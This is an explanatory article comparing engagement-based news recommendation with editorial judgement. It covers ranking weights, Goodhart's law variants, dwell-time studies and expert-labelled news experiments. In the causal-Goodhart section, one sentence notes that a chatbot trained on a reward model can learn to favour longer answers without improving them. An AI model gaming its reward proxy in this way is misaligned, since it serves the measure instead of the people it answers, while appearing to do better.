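# Engagement metrics and editorial judgement in recommendation systems: where they diverge and how expert ratings are used

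## Engagement, editorial judgement and Goodhart's law

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video or the articles on a news app's opening screen. Most recommenders order items by predicting what the user will do with them. Engineers call these actions engagement, and an engagement metric is any measure of them, such as shares, watch time, click-through rate (the share of displays that lead to a click) or dwell time (the time a reader spends on an item after opening it). News editors also select and order items, but they rely on editorial judgement, a professional decision about how important or good a story is and how prominently to show it. The two orderings often disagree. How far they disagree is a separate question from whether optimising for engagement makes the disagreement worse,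 and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on the other.

### From logged actions to a ranking score

The earliest recommenders relied on users' ratings. GroupLens, built in the 1990s for the Usenet discussion boards, collected ratings that users gave with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. But most people did not bother to rate every post they read or film they watched, according to *Beyond Engagement*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI's account of its 2020 workshop for researchers, journalists and platform staff. Designers turned to what people were already doing, such as clicking headlines and buying products. By the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on a user's click history. Logged actions like these, which serve as training data without users being asked anything, are called behavioural feedback (also "implicit feedback" in the technical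 literature).

Each time the system displays an item, the log records who saw it and what they did next. Engineers train a model on millions of these records, and the model then estimates, for a new pairing of user and item, the probability of each possible action. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the ranking score, and the feed is the list of items sorted by it:

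$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,p(a\mid u,i)$$

Here $p(a\mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $a$ on item $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight for that action. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes such a sum as the core of the typical ranking algorithm, often with hundreds of additional terms. The report came out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms.

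Platforms usually keep their weights secret, but in August 2026 the social network X published its own. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting the post. The table applies four of these weights to two invented posts about the same city budget, one a plain summary and the other a provocation.

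| Action | Weight | Summary: probability | Summary: contribution | Provocation: probability | Provocation: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.150 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00002 | −0.005 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |
| Score | | | 0.105 | | 0.167 |

The provocative post ranks higher because its predicted replies outweigh everything else in the score, even though the model predicts fewer likes, fewer copied links and five times as many reports for it. The score does not distinguish a reply thanking the author from one calling the author an idiot.

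X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action. It does not count past likes or reports. When the weights came out, many people divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code explaining the mistake. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would barely affect the score. Dwell time enters the same sum as a predicted number of seconds, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that goes through the code, puts its weight at 0.004 per second.

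People set these weights without a firm method. Platforms want the combination that keeps users coming back over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate it. Experiments can test only a few combinations, and in observational data, heavy users differ from light users in ways that are hard to adjust for.

Engagement logs are useful because they are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect, since every session produces more. They are also specific to each user, unlike an editor's opinion of an article. Other kinds of user feedback are harder to collect. People tire of surveys, and workshop participants who ran recommenders told Partnership on AI that only one or two percent of their users ever adjust a control. Ranking by predicted engagement also increases use, as companies want it to. From 2016, Twitter (now X) kept a holdout group, a set of users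 left on a different version for a long time to measure the effect of the main one. Those users had a chronological feed and saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Engagement also dominates recommendations at public-interest organisations such as the BBC.

### What editors weigh

An editor choosing the lead story weighs things that engagement logs record little about. A court ruling on pensions may matter to millions of people who will never open the story. A striking claim may be false, and few readers who share it will have checked. One newsroom may spend months on an investigation that six others rewrite in an hour, and readers click on whichever version they see. People also need some information, such as a flood warning or the deadline for registering to vote, whether or not it interests them.

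Older news organisations treat these considerations as obligations. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) lists public trust, democratic values and accurate, regularly updated information among them, and describes editors who want a say in which articles a recommender may consider and in how well its output fits the organisation's mission. For some broadcasters the obligation is legal, and *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) points to licences that require them to support a public interest defined in statute. Researchers have tried to build such aims into software. *Incorporation of journalistic approaches into algorithm design* (2025) cites a review of 183 papers on news recommenders designed to serve values "beyond accuracy", where accuracy means how well the system predicts what a reader will choose. These values include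 diversity and serendipity, which means a welcome find that the reader was not looking for.

To compare any of this with engagement, someone has to turn it into numbers. The usual route is expert annotation: an editor or trained rater labels each item under stated criteria. The result is a quality score, which differs from an engagement prediction in that it belongs to the item and stays the same whoever is looking. (Fixed rules, or a model that has learned from raters' labels, can also produce one.)

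But editorial judgement is an imperfect standard. Editors disagree with one another, and they often cannot say how much of a desirable quality is enough. The News Quality Initiative, which convened panels of journalists to define goals for news feeds, found that four outlets supplied 85 of 100 top-five articles in a feed for Des Moines. The initiative called for more diversity of outlets in its report but did not specify an acceptable number.

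Engagement metrics can miss commercial value as well as editorial value. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026), a study of a news publisher whose editors choose the content, argues that optimising for clicks, time on site and sharing may undermine subscriptions, which increasingly pay for the journalism. A publisher would therefore have a commercial reason to distrust its click counts, even if it had no interest in civic duty.

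The obvious example of the mismatch is clickbait, where a headline or picture attracts clicks that the content does not justify. According to Partnership on AI, early news recommenders defined "valuable to user" as "user clicked on the headline". Under that definition, clickbait counts as valuable whenever users click on it.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

A click count used to estimate value is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the thing one wants. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants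 of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which this happens.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy is imperfect. If the measure equals the goal plus random noise, the item with the highest score probably has a high value on the goal and a lot of favourable noise. The most-clicked story of the day is often a decent story with an unusually good photograph, and its editorial value is lower than its clicks suggest. No choice of metric avoids this, but the effect is mild. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that it seems the easiest variant to correct, using Bayes' rule, which here means discounting the score by the known unreliability of the proxy.

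In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works over its ordinary range but fails at extreme values. Among ordinary articles, those with more shares may well contain more useful reporting, while the few most-shared articles are hoaxes. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A discount estimated on ordinary articles does not help with articles of a different kind, such as these hoaxes.

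Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy, or something connected to it, and the goal does not change with it. Long investigations hold readers for longer, but a newsroom that pads its short items will raise dwell time without adding any reporting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem for chatbots. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are longer, a system that learns to favour length will produce longer answers without improving their quality.

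Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. A publisher who learns that a feed weights replies heavily can end every story with a question designed to start a quarrel. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after the (possibly apocryphal) colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras. X appears to have had this problem with its own weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the public code, Mick reports that in November 2026 the company added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. The ranking is meant to ignore predicted replies for posts labelled as fishing for them. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live because one switch is missing from the public code.

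*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to the blog post in which Garrabrant first proposed the list, objects that the regressional case does not feel like what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it must be very broad. The objection has some force, and a numerical example shows where.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newsroom has 10,000 articles and an editor has scored all of them. Suppose also that engagement and editorial value, measured in standard deviations from their averages, follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3. An article with engagement $u$ then has an expected editorial value of $0.3u$.

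The top 1% by engagement is a hundred articles, with a cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Their average engagement is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share selected, or $0.0267/0.01 = 2.67$. Their average editorial value is $0.3 \times 2.67 = 0.80$. An editor who picked the best hundred by editorial value would get an average of 2.67.

An average of 0.80 is much better than the zero expected from a random draw, but it is 70% below the best achievable average, and the editor would rate about one in five of the chosen articles below average. Within the chosen hundred, the correlation between engagement and editorial value is only about 0.1, because all these articles have very high engagement and the small differences left among them carry little information. Anyone who studied only the "most read" list would conclude that clicks and quality are almost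 unrelated, which is nearly true for that list.

Selecting more strictly for engagement still raises editorial value. The top 10% by engagement average 0.53 on editorial value, and the top 0.1% average 1.01. If this were all there was to Goodhart's law, the advice would be to keep maximising clicks but expect smaller gains in editorial value than in engagement.

Clickbait changes the picture. Replace 40 of the 10,000 articles with items that sit about 3 standard deviations above average on engagement and 2 below average on editorial value. All 40 make the top hundred. The remaining 60 places go to ordinary articles, which average 0.85. The hundred together now average

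$$\frac{60 \times 0.85 - 40 \times 2}{100} = -0.29$$

which is worse than picking articles out of a hat. Thirty clickbait items would have been enough to push the average just below zero.

The correlation across all 10,000 articles, meanwhile, falls only from 0.30 to about 0.27. A careful newsroom might check its engagement metric against editors' scores on a random sample of 500 articles before adopting it. About two of the 500 would be clickbait, so the check would give much the same result as before. The metric becomes less reliable in the range of scores the recommender draws from, and a random sample includes few articles in that range.

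This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law if the 40 items were there all along, and the adversarial variant if publishers wrote them because they had worked out what the ranking favours.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a general version of the contrast. They write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ an independent error, and study the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the items with the highest $M$. With normal errors, this correlation goes to zero as selection narrows, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the correlation among the top items turns negative and further selection does harm. By their rule of thumb for such thick-tailed errors, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can already be counterproductive when the correlation between measure and goal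 is 0.9, a level few engagement metrics could reach. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

*Preference-based learning for news headline recommendation* (2025) reports that engagement with headlines on social media follows a power law, so the normal curve in the example is a simplification. But a long tail in the click counts doesn't settle whether this applies to news, because a ranking depends only on order. Stretching the engagement scale until it had a power-law tail, without reordering the articles, would leave the same hundred articles on top, with the same 0.80. The result depends on which articles are in the tail, and an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, gives some reason for concern. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent, posts that users called "bad for the world" were more common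 than average and those they called "good for the world" were less common. The judges were ordinary users and the scale was reach, so the analysis is related to the clickbait example but doesn't test it directly.

### Standing gaps and Goodhart divergences

In the example, readers' and editors' choices had a correlation of only 0.3 before anyone built a recommender. A difference like this, which exists before any system optimises for either set of choices, is a standing gap. A Goodhart divergence is the weakening of the link between proxy and goal when someone selects for the proxy or makes it a target. If publishers respond to the ranking with 40 pieces of clickbait and the top hundred falls from 0.80 to −0.29, that fall is a Goodhart divergence. The regressional shortfall, 0.80 where 2.67 was possible, is hard to classify as either. It appears only when someone selects, but it follows by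 arithmetic from the standing gap, and no one has changed their behaviour. The critic of the taxonomy was pointing to this difficulty.

Measuring a standing gap between readers and editors requires comparing what each group chose from the stories available to both on the same day. However, readers tend to click on what they see first, and editors usually decide what that is. Clicks from an edited front page therefore partly reflect the editors' choices, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

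A comparison of that kind cannot establish a Goodhart divergence, however large the gap it finds. The optimisation pressure has to change, as when a feed switches from chronological order to ranking, a company raises the weight on replies, or an experimenter assigns users at random to one version or the other. Quality also has to be measured the same way on both sides of the change. Both conditions are easy to meet in a simulation. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, built an artificial network whose members either cooperate or cheat, with a recommender that proposes new neighbours to members who want to replace a cheat. Engagement was the number of these switches. Among simple fixed rules, recommending cheats produced the most engagement, since a member who gets another cheat as a neighbour soon wants to switch again. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement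 usually left the network worse off than recommenders trained for cooperation.

Evidence from real feeds is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared each user's "For You" feed, which X ranks by predicted engagement, with the "Following" feed of accounts the user had chosen. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach "For You" than posts that matched them. This comparison is closer to a test of optimisation pressure than a single list of popular posts would be. But "For You" also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the feeds differ in which posts are available as well as how they are ranked. The comparison also relies on users' stated values, which an editor might not share.

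Cunningham and colleagues warn against using only the posts a feed has already shown to check whether engaging posts are worse, because the feed's selection can itself make quality and engagement look negatively related. This would happen if the two were unrelated across all posts, but the feed showed a post only when the sum of its quality and predicted engagement scores exceeded a threshold. A post with low predicted engagement would then appear only if its quality was high, and a low-quality post only if its predicted engagement was high. Many participants at their workshop did believe that a negative relationship exists across all posts, and some called it large, but they drew on more than comparisons of posts already shown.

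Random assignment deals with all of these difficulties except the effect of ranking on the people who write the posts. The long-running experiments with chronological feeds measured only effects on viewers. When a publisher rewrites headlines to suit the ranked feed, the holdout group sees those headlines too. Both groups get worse headlines, so the difference between them can be close to zero even while the quality of all the posts declines.

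## Dwell time at Yahoo and in later news apps

Clickbait collects its clicks before anyone has read the article. Dwell time starts counting after the click, so a headline that disappoints ought to produce a short visit. In 2014 Yi, Hong and colleagues, a team at Yahoo, argued in *Beyond Clicks* that dwell time is a better sign of what a reader values than the click itself. (YouTube had by then moved from clicks to watch time.)

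### Logging, normalising and ranking at Yahoo

A web server records when a reader requests a page, but not when the reader stops looking at it. Yahoo's pages therefore carried a script that reported when the page had loaded, when its tab came to the front, when the reader switched away and when the page closed. Dwell time was the time the page spent in front. Because scripts do not always run, the team also estimated dwell time from server logs, using the gap between one click and the reader's next action. This estimate is cruder because it counts breaks, such as lunch, as reading time, and it cannot cover the last article of a visit, which has no next action.

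Raw seconds were not comparable with one another. Yahoo's users spent less time per article on phones and tablets than on desktop computers, and less on a slideshow than on an article. But within any one combination of device and content type, the logarithm of dwell time roughly followed a normal curve. The team took the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the log times in each combination $c$, and turned each visit of $t$ seconds into a standard score. They then converted the score back into the equivalent number of seconds on an article, using the mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$ for articles:

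$$z=\frac{\ln t-\mu_c}{\sigma_c},\qquad t'=\exp(\mu_a+\sigma_a z)$$

In an invented example, a typical slideshow visit on a phone lasts 15 seconds and a typical article visit lasts 60 seconds, and the log times have a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Someone who spends 45 seconds on a slideshow has stayed three times as long as usual, so $z = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and the visit counts as 180 seconds of article reading. Without the conversion, 45 seconds would suggest slightly less interest than a typical article visit.

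The ranking model used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. It was normally trained to predict clicks. Yahoo tried training it to predict dwell time instead, and also tried training it on clicks but giving more weight to those that led to long visits. Both versions ranked logged items somewhat better than the original model, and dwell time also did better in a live test, with no loss of clicks. These tests all scored the models on users' behaviour, so they support dwell time as a guide to what readers want. No editor rated the top-ranked articles, so the tests don't show whether dwell time is any closer than clicks to editorial judgement.

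Twelve years later, dwell time has not replaced clicks in news recommendation. Most published live tests on large news platforms have used click-through rate as their main measure, according to the review in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*. At Aftenposten, the Norwegian newspaper that paper studies, the standard ranking score for automatically placed articles was based half on recent clicks and a quarter on click-through rate. The remaining quarter combined an article's age with a news value that journalists set on publication. A personalised version, which the newspaper has since adopted, bases 20% of the score on each reader's predicted interest, which is also derived from clicks. Aftenposten logs reading time and scroll depth, but the study used them only to judge the results. Time per click rose by 1.67% with personalisation. Social feeds use dwell time more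 directly. At X's published weight of 0.004 per second, 25 seconds of predicted dwell time add as much to a post's score as a 2% predicted chance of a reply.

Much of a news service's log records reading that its recommender may not have prompted, whichever signal the service learns from. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news recommender, compared 11,440 clicks with the lists logged for the same users on the same day. Only 11.29% of the clicks were on articles in those lists.

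### The 30-second rule

Search engines had the same problem earlier, since people often click on a result that doesn't answer their question. The usual fix, which goes back to a 2005 study by Fox and colleagues, was to count a click as satisfied if the searcher stayed on the page for at least 30 seconds. Early in 2014, Kim, Hassan and colleagues, in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, questioned whether one threshold could suit every page. One searcher in their data looked up "abdominal aortic aneurysm", spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page and, in the assessors' view, left dissatisfied, though the rule would count the click as satisfied. Another got a satisfactory answer about what to serve with chicken parm in 19 seconds, which is too short a visit to count under the rule.

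The team sampled 7,500 queries from ten days of logs at a large commercial search engine and asked assessors to judge each click, with a third assessor settling disagreements. They judged 82.8% of the clicks satisfied. A rule that called every click satisfied would therefore have been right 83% of the time, which is a baseline for judging any threshold. To make the test harder, the researchers reduced the data to 3,204 clicks, half of them satisfied and half not. On these, a model using only dwell time was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using the topic, the type of query and the reading difficulty of the page, without dwell time, was right 74% of the time. Adding raw dwell time to it made no significant difference.

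Dwell time in seconds became useful once the model accounted for the kind of page. The researchers took another 104,000 clicks and treated a click as dissatisfied if the searcher then reworded the query. For each kind of page, they estimated one curve of dwell times for satisfied clicks and another for dissatisfied clicks. The two curves crossed at about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderate ones and over 200 for difficult ones. On difficult pages, the most common dwell time for dissatisfied clicks was more than 50 seconds, which the 30-second rule would have counted as a success. Features built from such curves raised accuracy to 81%.

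The crossing points can't directly replace the 30-second threshold because they come from data with equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks. On real traffic, where most clicks satisfy, a click becomes more likely than not to be satisfied at a much shorter dwell time. The assessors also had to guess whether strangers were satisfied, although they could see the searches before and after. In news, there is usually no query to guess from. A reader who opens a story about a flood may want every detail, or may only want to know whether her town is under water.

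### Length, topic, photographs and interruptions

Dwell time depends less on an article's length than one might expect. Seki and Yoshida (2018), in *Analysis of User Dwell Time by Category in News Application*, studied a week of reading in July 2017 on Gunosy, a Japanese news app. For the most-viewed tenth of pages in each of eight categories, they compared each page's median dwell time with its length. The correlation was 0.60 for politics, 0.56 for sport and 0.53 for international news, but only 0.31 for entertainment and 0.25 for technology. Across all the pages it was 0.29. Correcting dwell time for length would therefore make much less difference for technology news than for politics.

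Photographs are part of the reason, because they make a page longer without adding anything to read. Gunosy's list of stories also crops a thumbnail around a person's face, so some readers tap only to see the whole picture and then go back. Similarly, if a headline gives the result of a mayoral election, a reader may need only a few seconds to confirm it.

Seki and Yoshida looked at the 321 pages with the shortest dwell times to see how common such cases were. The headline held enough information on 79% of the pages and matched the text on 77%. It brought a photograph to mind on 85%, and 65% of the pages contained a suitable one. They concluded that readers may well be satisfied with a page they leave quickly. But one of the two made all of these judgements alone and nobody asked the readers, so the figures make the explanation plausible but don't show how many readers left satisfied.

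A second study of the same app, *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest in a News Application* (Homma, Seki and colleagues, 2020), used far more data, with 3.25 million clicks by about 12,000 regular users in April 2020. Users returned to the list within five seconds in 28% of the visits. The researchers grouped users by the words in the headlines they had clicked, and typical dwell times differed a good deal between the groups.

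| Main interest of the group | Median dwell time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Idol groups and bikini models | 8.1 |
| Cooking and lifestyle | 12.9 |
| Entertainment | 22.2 |
| Politics, domestic news and COVID-19 | 26.7 |

The cooking pages were the longest, yet their readers left quickly, so page length does not explain the differences in dwell time. Someone choosing dinner can look at the photograph and the ingredients and move on. A recommender that favoured long visits would shift its selection from recipes and pictures towards politics. Many editors would welcome that shift, although the recipe readers might have found what they wanted.

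The researchers also built two interest profiles for each user, one from visits of more than five seconds and the other from shorter visits. For 31% of users, the profiles fell into different interest groups. The researchers took this as evidence that short visits carry real information about people's interests. That conclusion is fair but limited, because both profiles consist of headline words, and a user chooses a headline before spending any time on the article. The result shows that people are drawn to different headlines in the two kinds of visit, but not that they liked the articles.

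Homma and colleagues took these people's continued use of the app as a sign that they were satisfied. This is weak evidence, because the sample included only people who used the app on at least five days and clicked at least 30 times, which excluded anyone whom short, disappointing visits had driven away. Continued use also depends on the whole app, and someone can put up with many bad articles because they want the weather and football coverage.

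Interruptions distort dwell time in the opposite direction. *A User Perspective on Time Spent*, by the media researchers Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer, draws on interviews with news users and recordings of people reading. One participant opened every promising headline in a new tab before reading any of them, so the articles sat open unread for a while. Another kept about 15 unread articles open, sometimes for two weeks. A script like Yahoo's, which checks which tab is in front, can exclude the time articles spend in background tabs. A third participant watched a television series while scrolling through an article. Yahoo's script would have counted that time, and so would a stricter measure that counts only time with scrolling or mouse movement.

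A few such visits can have a large effect on an average, which is why Seki and Yoshida used medians. *Neural News Recommendation with Negative Feedback* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports an average dwell time of 295 seconds on Microsoft's MSN News, where the average article had 719 words. Most adults could read an article of that length in about three minutes, so forgotten tabs are a more likely explanation for the extra time than people rereading the articles.

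### Correcting for length and for the reader

The obvious correction is to divide the number of words by the number of seconds. Wu, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *User Modeling with Click Preference and Reading Satisfaction for News Recommendation*, went a step further and compared the result with the reader's own habits. If article $i$ has $n_i$ words and the reader spends $t_i$ seconds on it, the reading speed is $v_i = n_i/t_i$. The personalised reading speed divides this by the reader's average speed over the $K$ articles in her history:

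$$\hat v_i=\frac{v_i}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}v_j}$$

If two readers each spend 100 seconds on a 600-word article, raw dwell time would treat their visits as equal. Both go through it at 6 words per second. The first usually reads 3 words per second, so her personalised speed is 2, and she went through this article unusually fast. The second usually reads 24 words per second, so his personalised speed is 0.25, and he read carefully by his standards.

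The system then takes the base-2 logarithm and rounds it down, which puts the first visit in group 1 and the second in group −2. In training, the model learns how much the articles in each group should count towards a reader's profile, without a built-in assumption that slow reading is good. It is trained at the same time to predict whether the reader will click, based on the headline, and how fast she will read relative to her usual speed, based on the body text. The second task makes the model less likely to recommend articles with an attractive headline and a body that the reader will rush through.

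The test used 500,000 page views from Microsoft News in autumn 2019. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that the model scores an article the reader clicked above one they saw and ignored. Guessing gives 50%. The gains over clicks alone were small but consistent. The best existing model that used only clicks reached 62.6%, weighting clicks by dwell time, as Yahoo had proposed, gave 63.2%, and using personalised reading speed gave 64.8%.

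But the formula measures reading speed only if the reader finished the article. The average in this data was 16.7 words per second, or about 1,000 words a minute, roughly four times as fast as most adults read. Someone who gives up on a 2,000-word investigation after two paragraphs gets a very high speed, as does someone who skims all of it. A single quick exit can also distort a reader's own average. If she reads nine articles at 4 words per second and glances at a 600-word article for two seconds, her average is 33.6, and her ordinary reading looks unusually careful by comparison. This doesn't change the order of her articles from slow to fast, but it makes comparisons with other readers less reliable.

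A simpler fix is to treat quick exits as dislikes. The 2021 paper, largely by the same researchers, counts any visit of under 10 seconds to an MSN News article as a negative click. The model builds one profile of a reader from the articles she stayed with and another from those she left, and compares each new article with both. One reader had left two Oscars stories after one and two seconds but spent 44 and 187 seconds on two about the Super Bowl. Adding the negative profile lowered the model's score for another Oscars story from 0.91 to 0.08 and raised its score for a Super Bowl story from 0.67 to 0.89. Over the whole test set, the AUC rose from 68.2% to 69.0%.

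This is hard to reconcile with the Japanese findings. If people often leave quickly because they got what they wanted, similar articles should still appeal to them. But on MSN News, resemblance to a quickly abandoned article counted against a new one in all ten training runs. Most likely, satisfaction and disappointment are both common reasons for leaving quickly, and disappointment was the more common one on MSN. Many of the articles with the highest share of quick exits had clickbait titles like "10 Secrets of Airline Food", which 73% of those who clicked left within 10 seconds. But the same list included a report on a Christmas coat drive for local students, which may have been short enough to read in less than 10 seconds.

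The researchers tested both fixes by checking whether they helped a model better predict the next click. This is the larger limitation for a comparison with editors, since these systems had adopted dwell time because clicks were a poor measure of value.

### Where time spent agrees with editors

Measuring dwell time instead of page views does shift some results in the direction editors would want. Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer cite a Swedish comparison from 2016 in which public affairs news made up 9% of page views but 20% of reading time. Relying on page views alone would have understated the public's interest in such news by about half.

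Gunosy provides a comparison with judgements of quality. Iizuka, Seki and Kato (2021), in *The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption*, had three members of the app's content quality team select articles with credible content, accurate expression and an honest headline. An article qualified only if all three agreed, and 537 did in 30 days. Another 4,472 counted as low quality because they contained vulgar, violent or cruel words. Readers clicked on the low-quality articles more often but scrolled less far through them. When the app put the high-quality articles in the top three positions for a random half of the users in a month-long test, clicks on articles fell by 3 to 4%, while sales through advertisements rose by about the same or a little more. Scroll depth is not dwell time, though the two share the advantage of starting after the click. The contrast is also a flattering one,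 because it leaves out the large middle group of articles that were neither excellent nor crude. (A laboratory study has since compared dwell time itself with experts' labels.)

*'Conscious commissioning'* (2020) describes how The Times of London used a dwell-time measure to reconsider what it published. The newspaper and an analytics company, Kit, took 1,000 articles from each section over 17 months and sorted them into 12 types of story. They relied mainly on a "dwell time index", which predicts how long a reader should take to reach a set point in an article. Exclusives did well and generic stories did badly. The Times then left 20% of the stories commissioned for print out of its digital editions, and its foreign desk began asking for fewer quick rewrites and more original reporting.

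Taneth Evans, then the paper's head of audience, said that the data "backs up what we want to hear". Findings that match what editors hoped for are a reason for some caution as well as satisfaction, and some results were less welcome. Court reports did poorly, although many editors would defend them as a public duty, and freakish, unexpected stories did very well. In the business section, stories that every outlet had did fine with subscribers. Evans suggested that some subscribers get their first business news of the day from The Times, so a story that is generic to an editor may be new to them. The review examined articles written before anyone at the paper was using its findings to decide what to commission, so it gives little indication of how reporters will behave once they know that editors are watching the index.

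The Guardian had a similar measure for years before it showed the results to readers. Its internal system compares the time people actively spend on an article with the article's length and gives it one to five clocks. In *The Guardian discovers what's 'deeply read'*, Chris Moran, the newspaper's head of editorial innovation, told Editor & Publisher that journalists had always cared about median reading time but could not tell what a good one was. They also needed a measure to balance page views because of the risk of clickbait. As the clocks proved useful, the newsroom paid less attention to shares on social media.

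In February 2024 the Guardian put a list called "Deeply read" beside "Most viewed" on its home pages. Ranking by reading time alone would have produced a strange list, since a few devoted readers sometimes give old or obscure articles very high reading times. As Moran explained to Nieman Lab (2024), the list is therefore limited to articles from the past 24 hours, uses eight hours of reading data and excludes anything with very low interest. These limits are editorial decisions about what belongs on a front page, which can't be derived from reading times.

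On launch day, the most-clicked story on the US site was about the political trouble that a court ruling on fertility treatment had caused for Republicans. The most deeply read one asked whether the *Dune* films were faithful to the book. An editor might be proud of both but would be unlikely to lead with *Dune*. Relative reading time favours articles that hold the attention of the people who open them, which is part of editorial quality, but it doesn't measure how many other people ought to know about the story.

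### Why readers stay

Even an accurate measurement of attention does not show the reason for it. One participant in the Dutch interviews criticised the journalism of a television news item but watched it closely because it was entertaining. Others read articles because the headline was so ridiculous that they had to find out what it meant. Short visits are also hard to interpret. *A User Perspective on Time Spent* describes practised news users who scan a long article in seconds, decide that it has some depth and save it for later, which the log records as a loss of interest.

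In *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, Christoph Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, points out that someone might finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her, or because she is checking whether it is true, and that watch time alone cannot reliably separate these reasons. Platforms have begun to let people explain what they want. Since October 2026, Facebook users have been able to describe in their own words what they want to see, but Meta combines these requests with its existing signals, including what people go on to watch. Trattner imagines someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the feed may keep showing her stories about the disease.

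## A laboratory test with expert-labelled news

Logs can't show why someone stayed on a page, but researchers can ask the reader. *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory study at Tsinghua University in Beijing that recorded what readers did with each news article and asked what they thought of it. Experts labelled the articles as high or low quality. The resulting dataset is small, but it combines clicks, dwell time, readers' opinions and expert labels for the same visits.

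### Labels, lists and questions

The team drew 500 articles at random from the logs of Sogou's news feed, a commercial mobile service in China, with 100 from each of five popular topics: society, entertainment, technology, history and sport. Three experts discussed each article and agreed on a single label, using four criteria. Authenticity meant credible content that was not invented or exaggerated. An article failed on value if it was full of vulgar, violent, bloody or pornographic material. Good expression meant objective, precise and informative writing with little repetition. A headline failed if it was incomplete, false, exaggerated, vulgar or inconsistent with the article.

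The researchers then made 16 lists of 15 articles, with the same number from each topic. They rotated high- and low-quality articles through the positions so that neither kind appeared nearer the top. Each of the 32 participants read four lists, for as long as they wanted. When participants tapped a headline, they first rated how much they expected to like the article. After reading it, they rated how much they had liked it, how good the content was and how well the headline matched the content. At the end of each list, they again rated every article they had seen, in random order.

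### More clicks for worse articles

The participants saw 1,920 headlines and clicked on 631. They clicked on 209 of the 576 low-quality ones, or 36.3%, and on 422 of the 1,344 high-quality ones, or 31.4%. The difference was significant at the 5% level in the authors' t-test. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.10, half the 0.2 that researchers usually call small.

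The counts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 9.5 percentage points. This is probably too narrow, because both the interval and the t-test treat the 1,920 displays as independent, although they came from 32 people and at most 240 articles. A few unusually appealing headlines could have produced a gap of this size.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is better. The team looked up the same articles in a week of Sogou's logs from October 2017, which held more than 1,500 interactions per article. Low-quality articles had an average click-through rate of 15.4%, compared with 8.4% for high-quality ones. In their Gunosy study, Iizuka and colleagues based their criteria on the Tsinghua ones and found a difference in the same direction across more than 10 million sessions.

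The wider gap on the live feed may not be a Goodhart divergence caused by Sogou's recommender, because the live feed differed from the laboratory in other ways too. Its positions were not balanced, and its users were much choosier than the laboratory participants, who had come to read news and clicked on a third of what they saw. The laboratory comparison is cleaner, but it can only show a standing gap, because the researchers fixed the lists in advance and nothing was optimising them for clicks.

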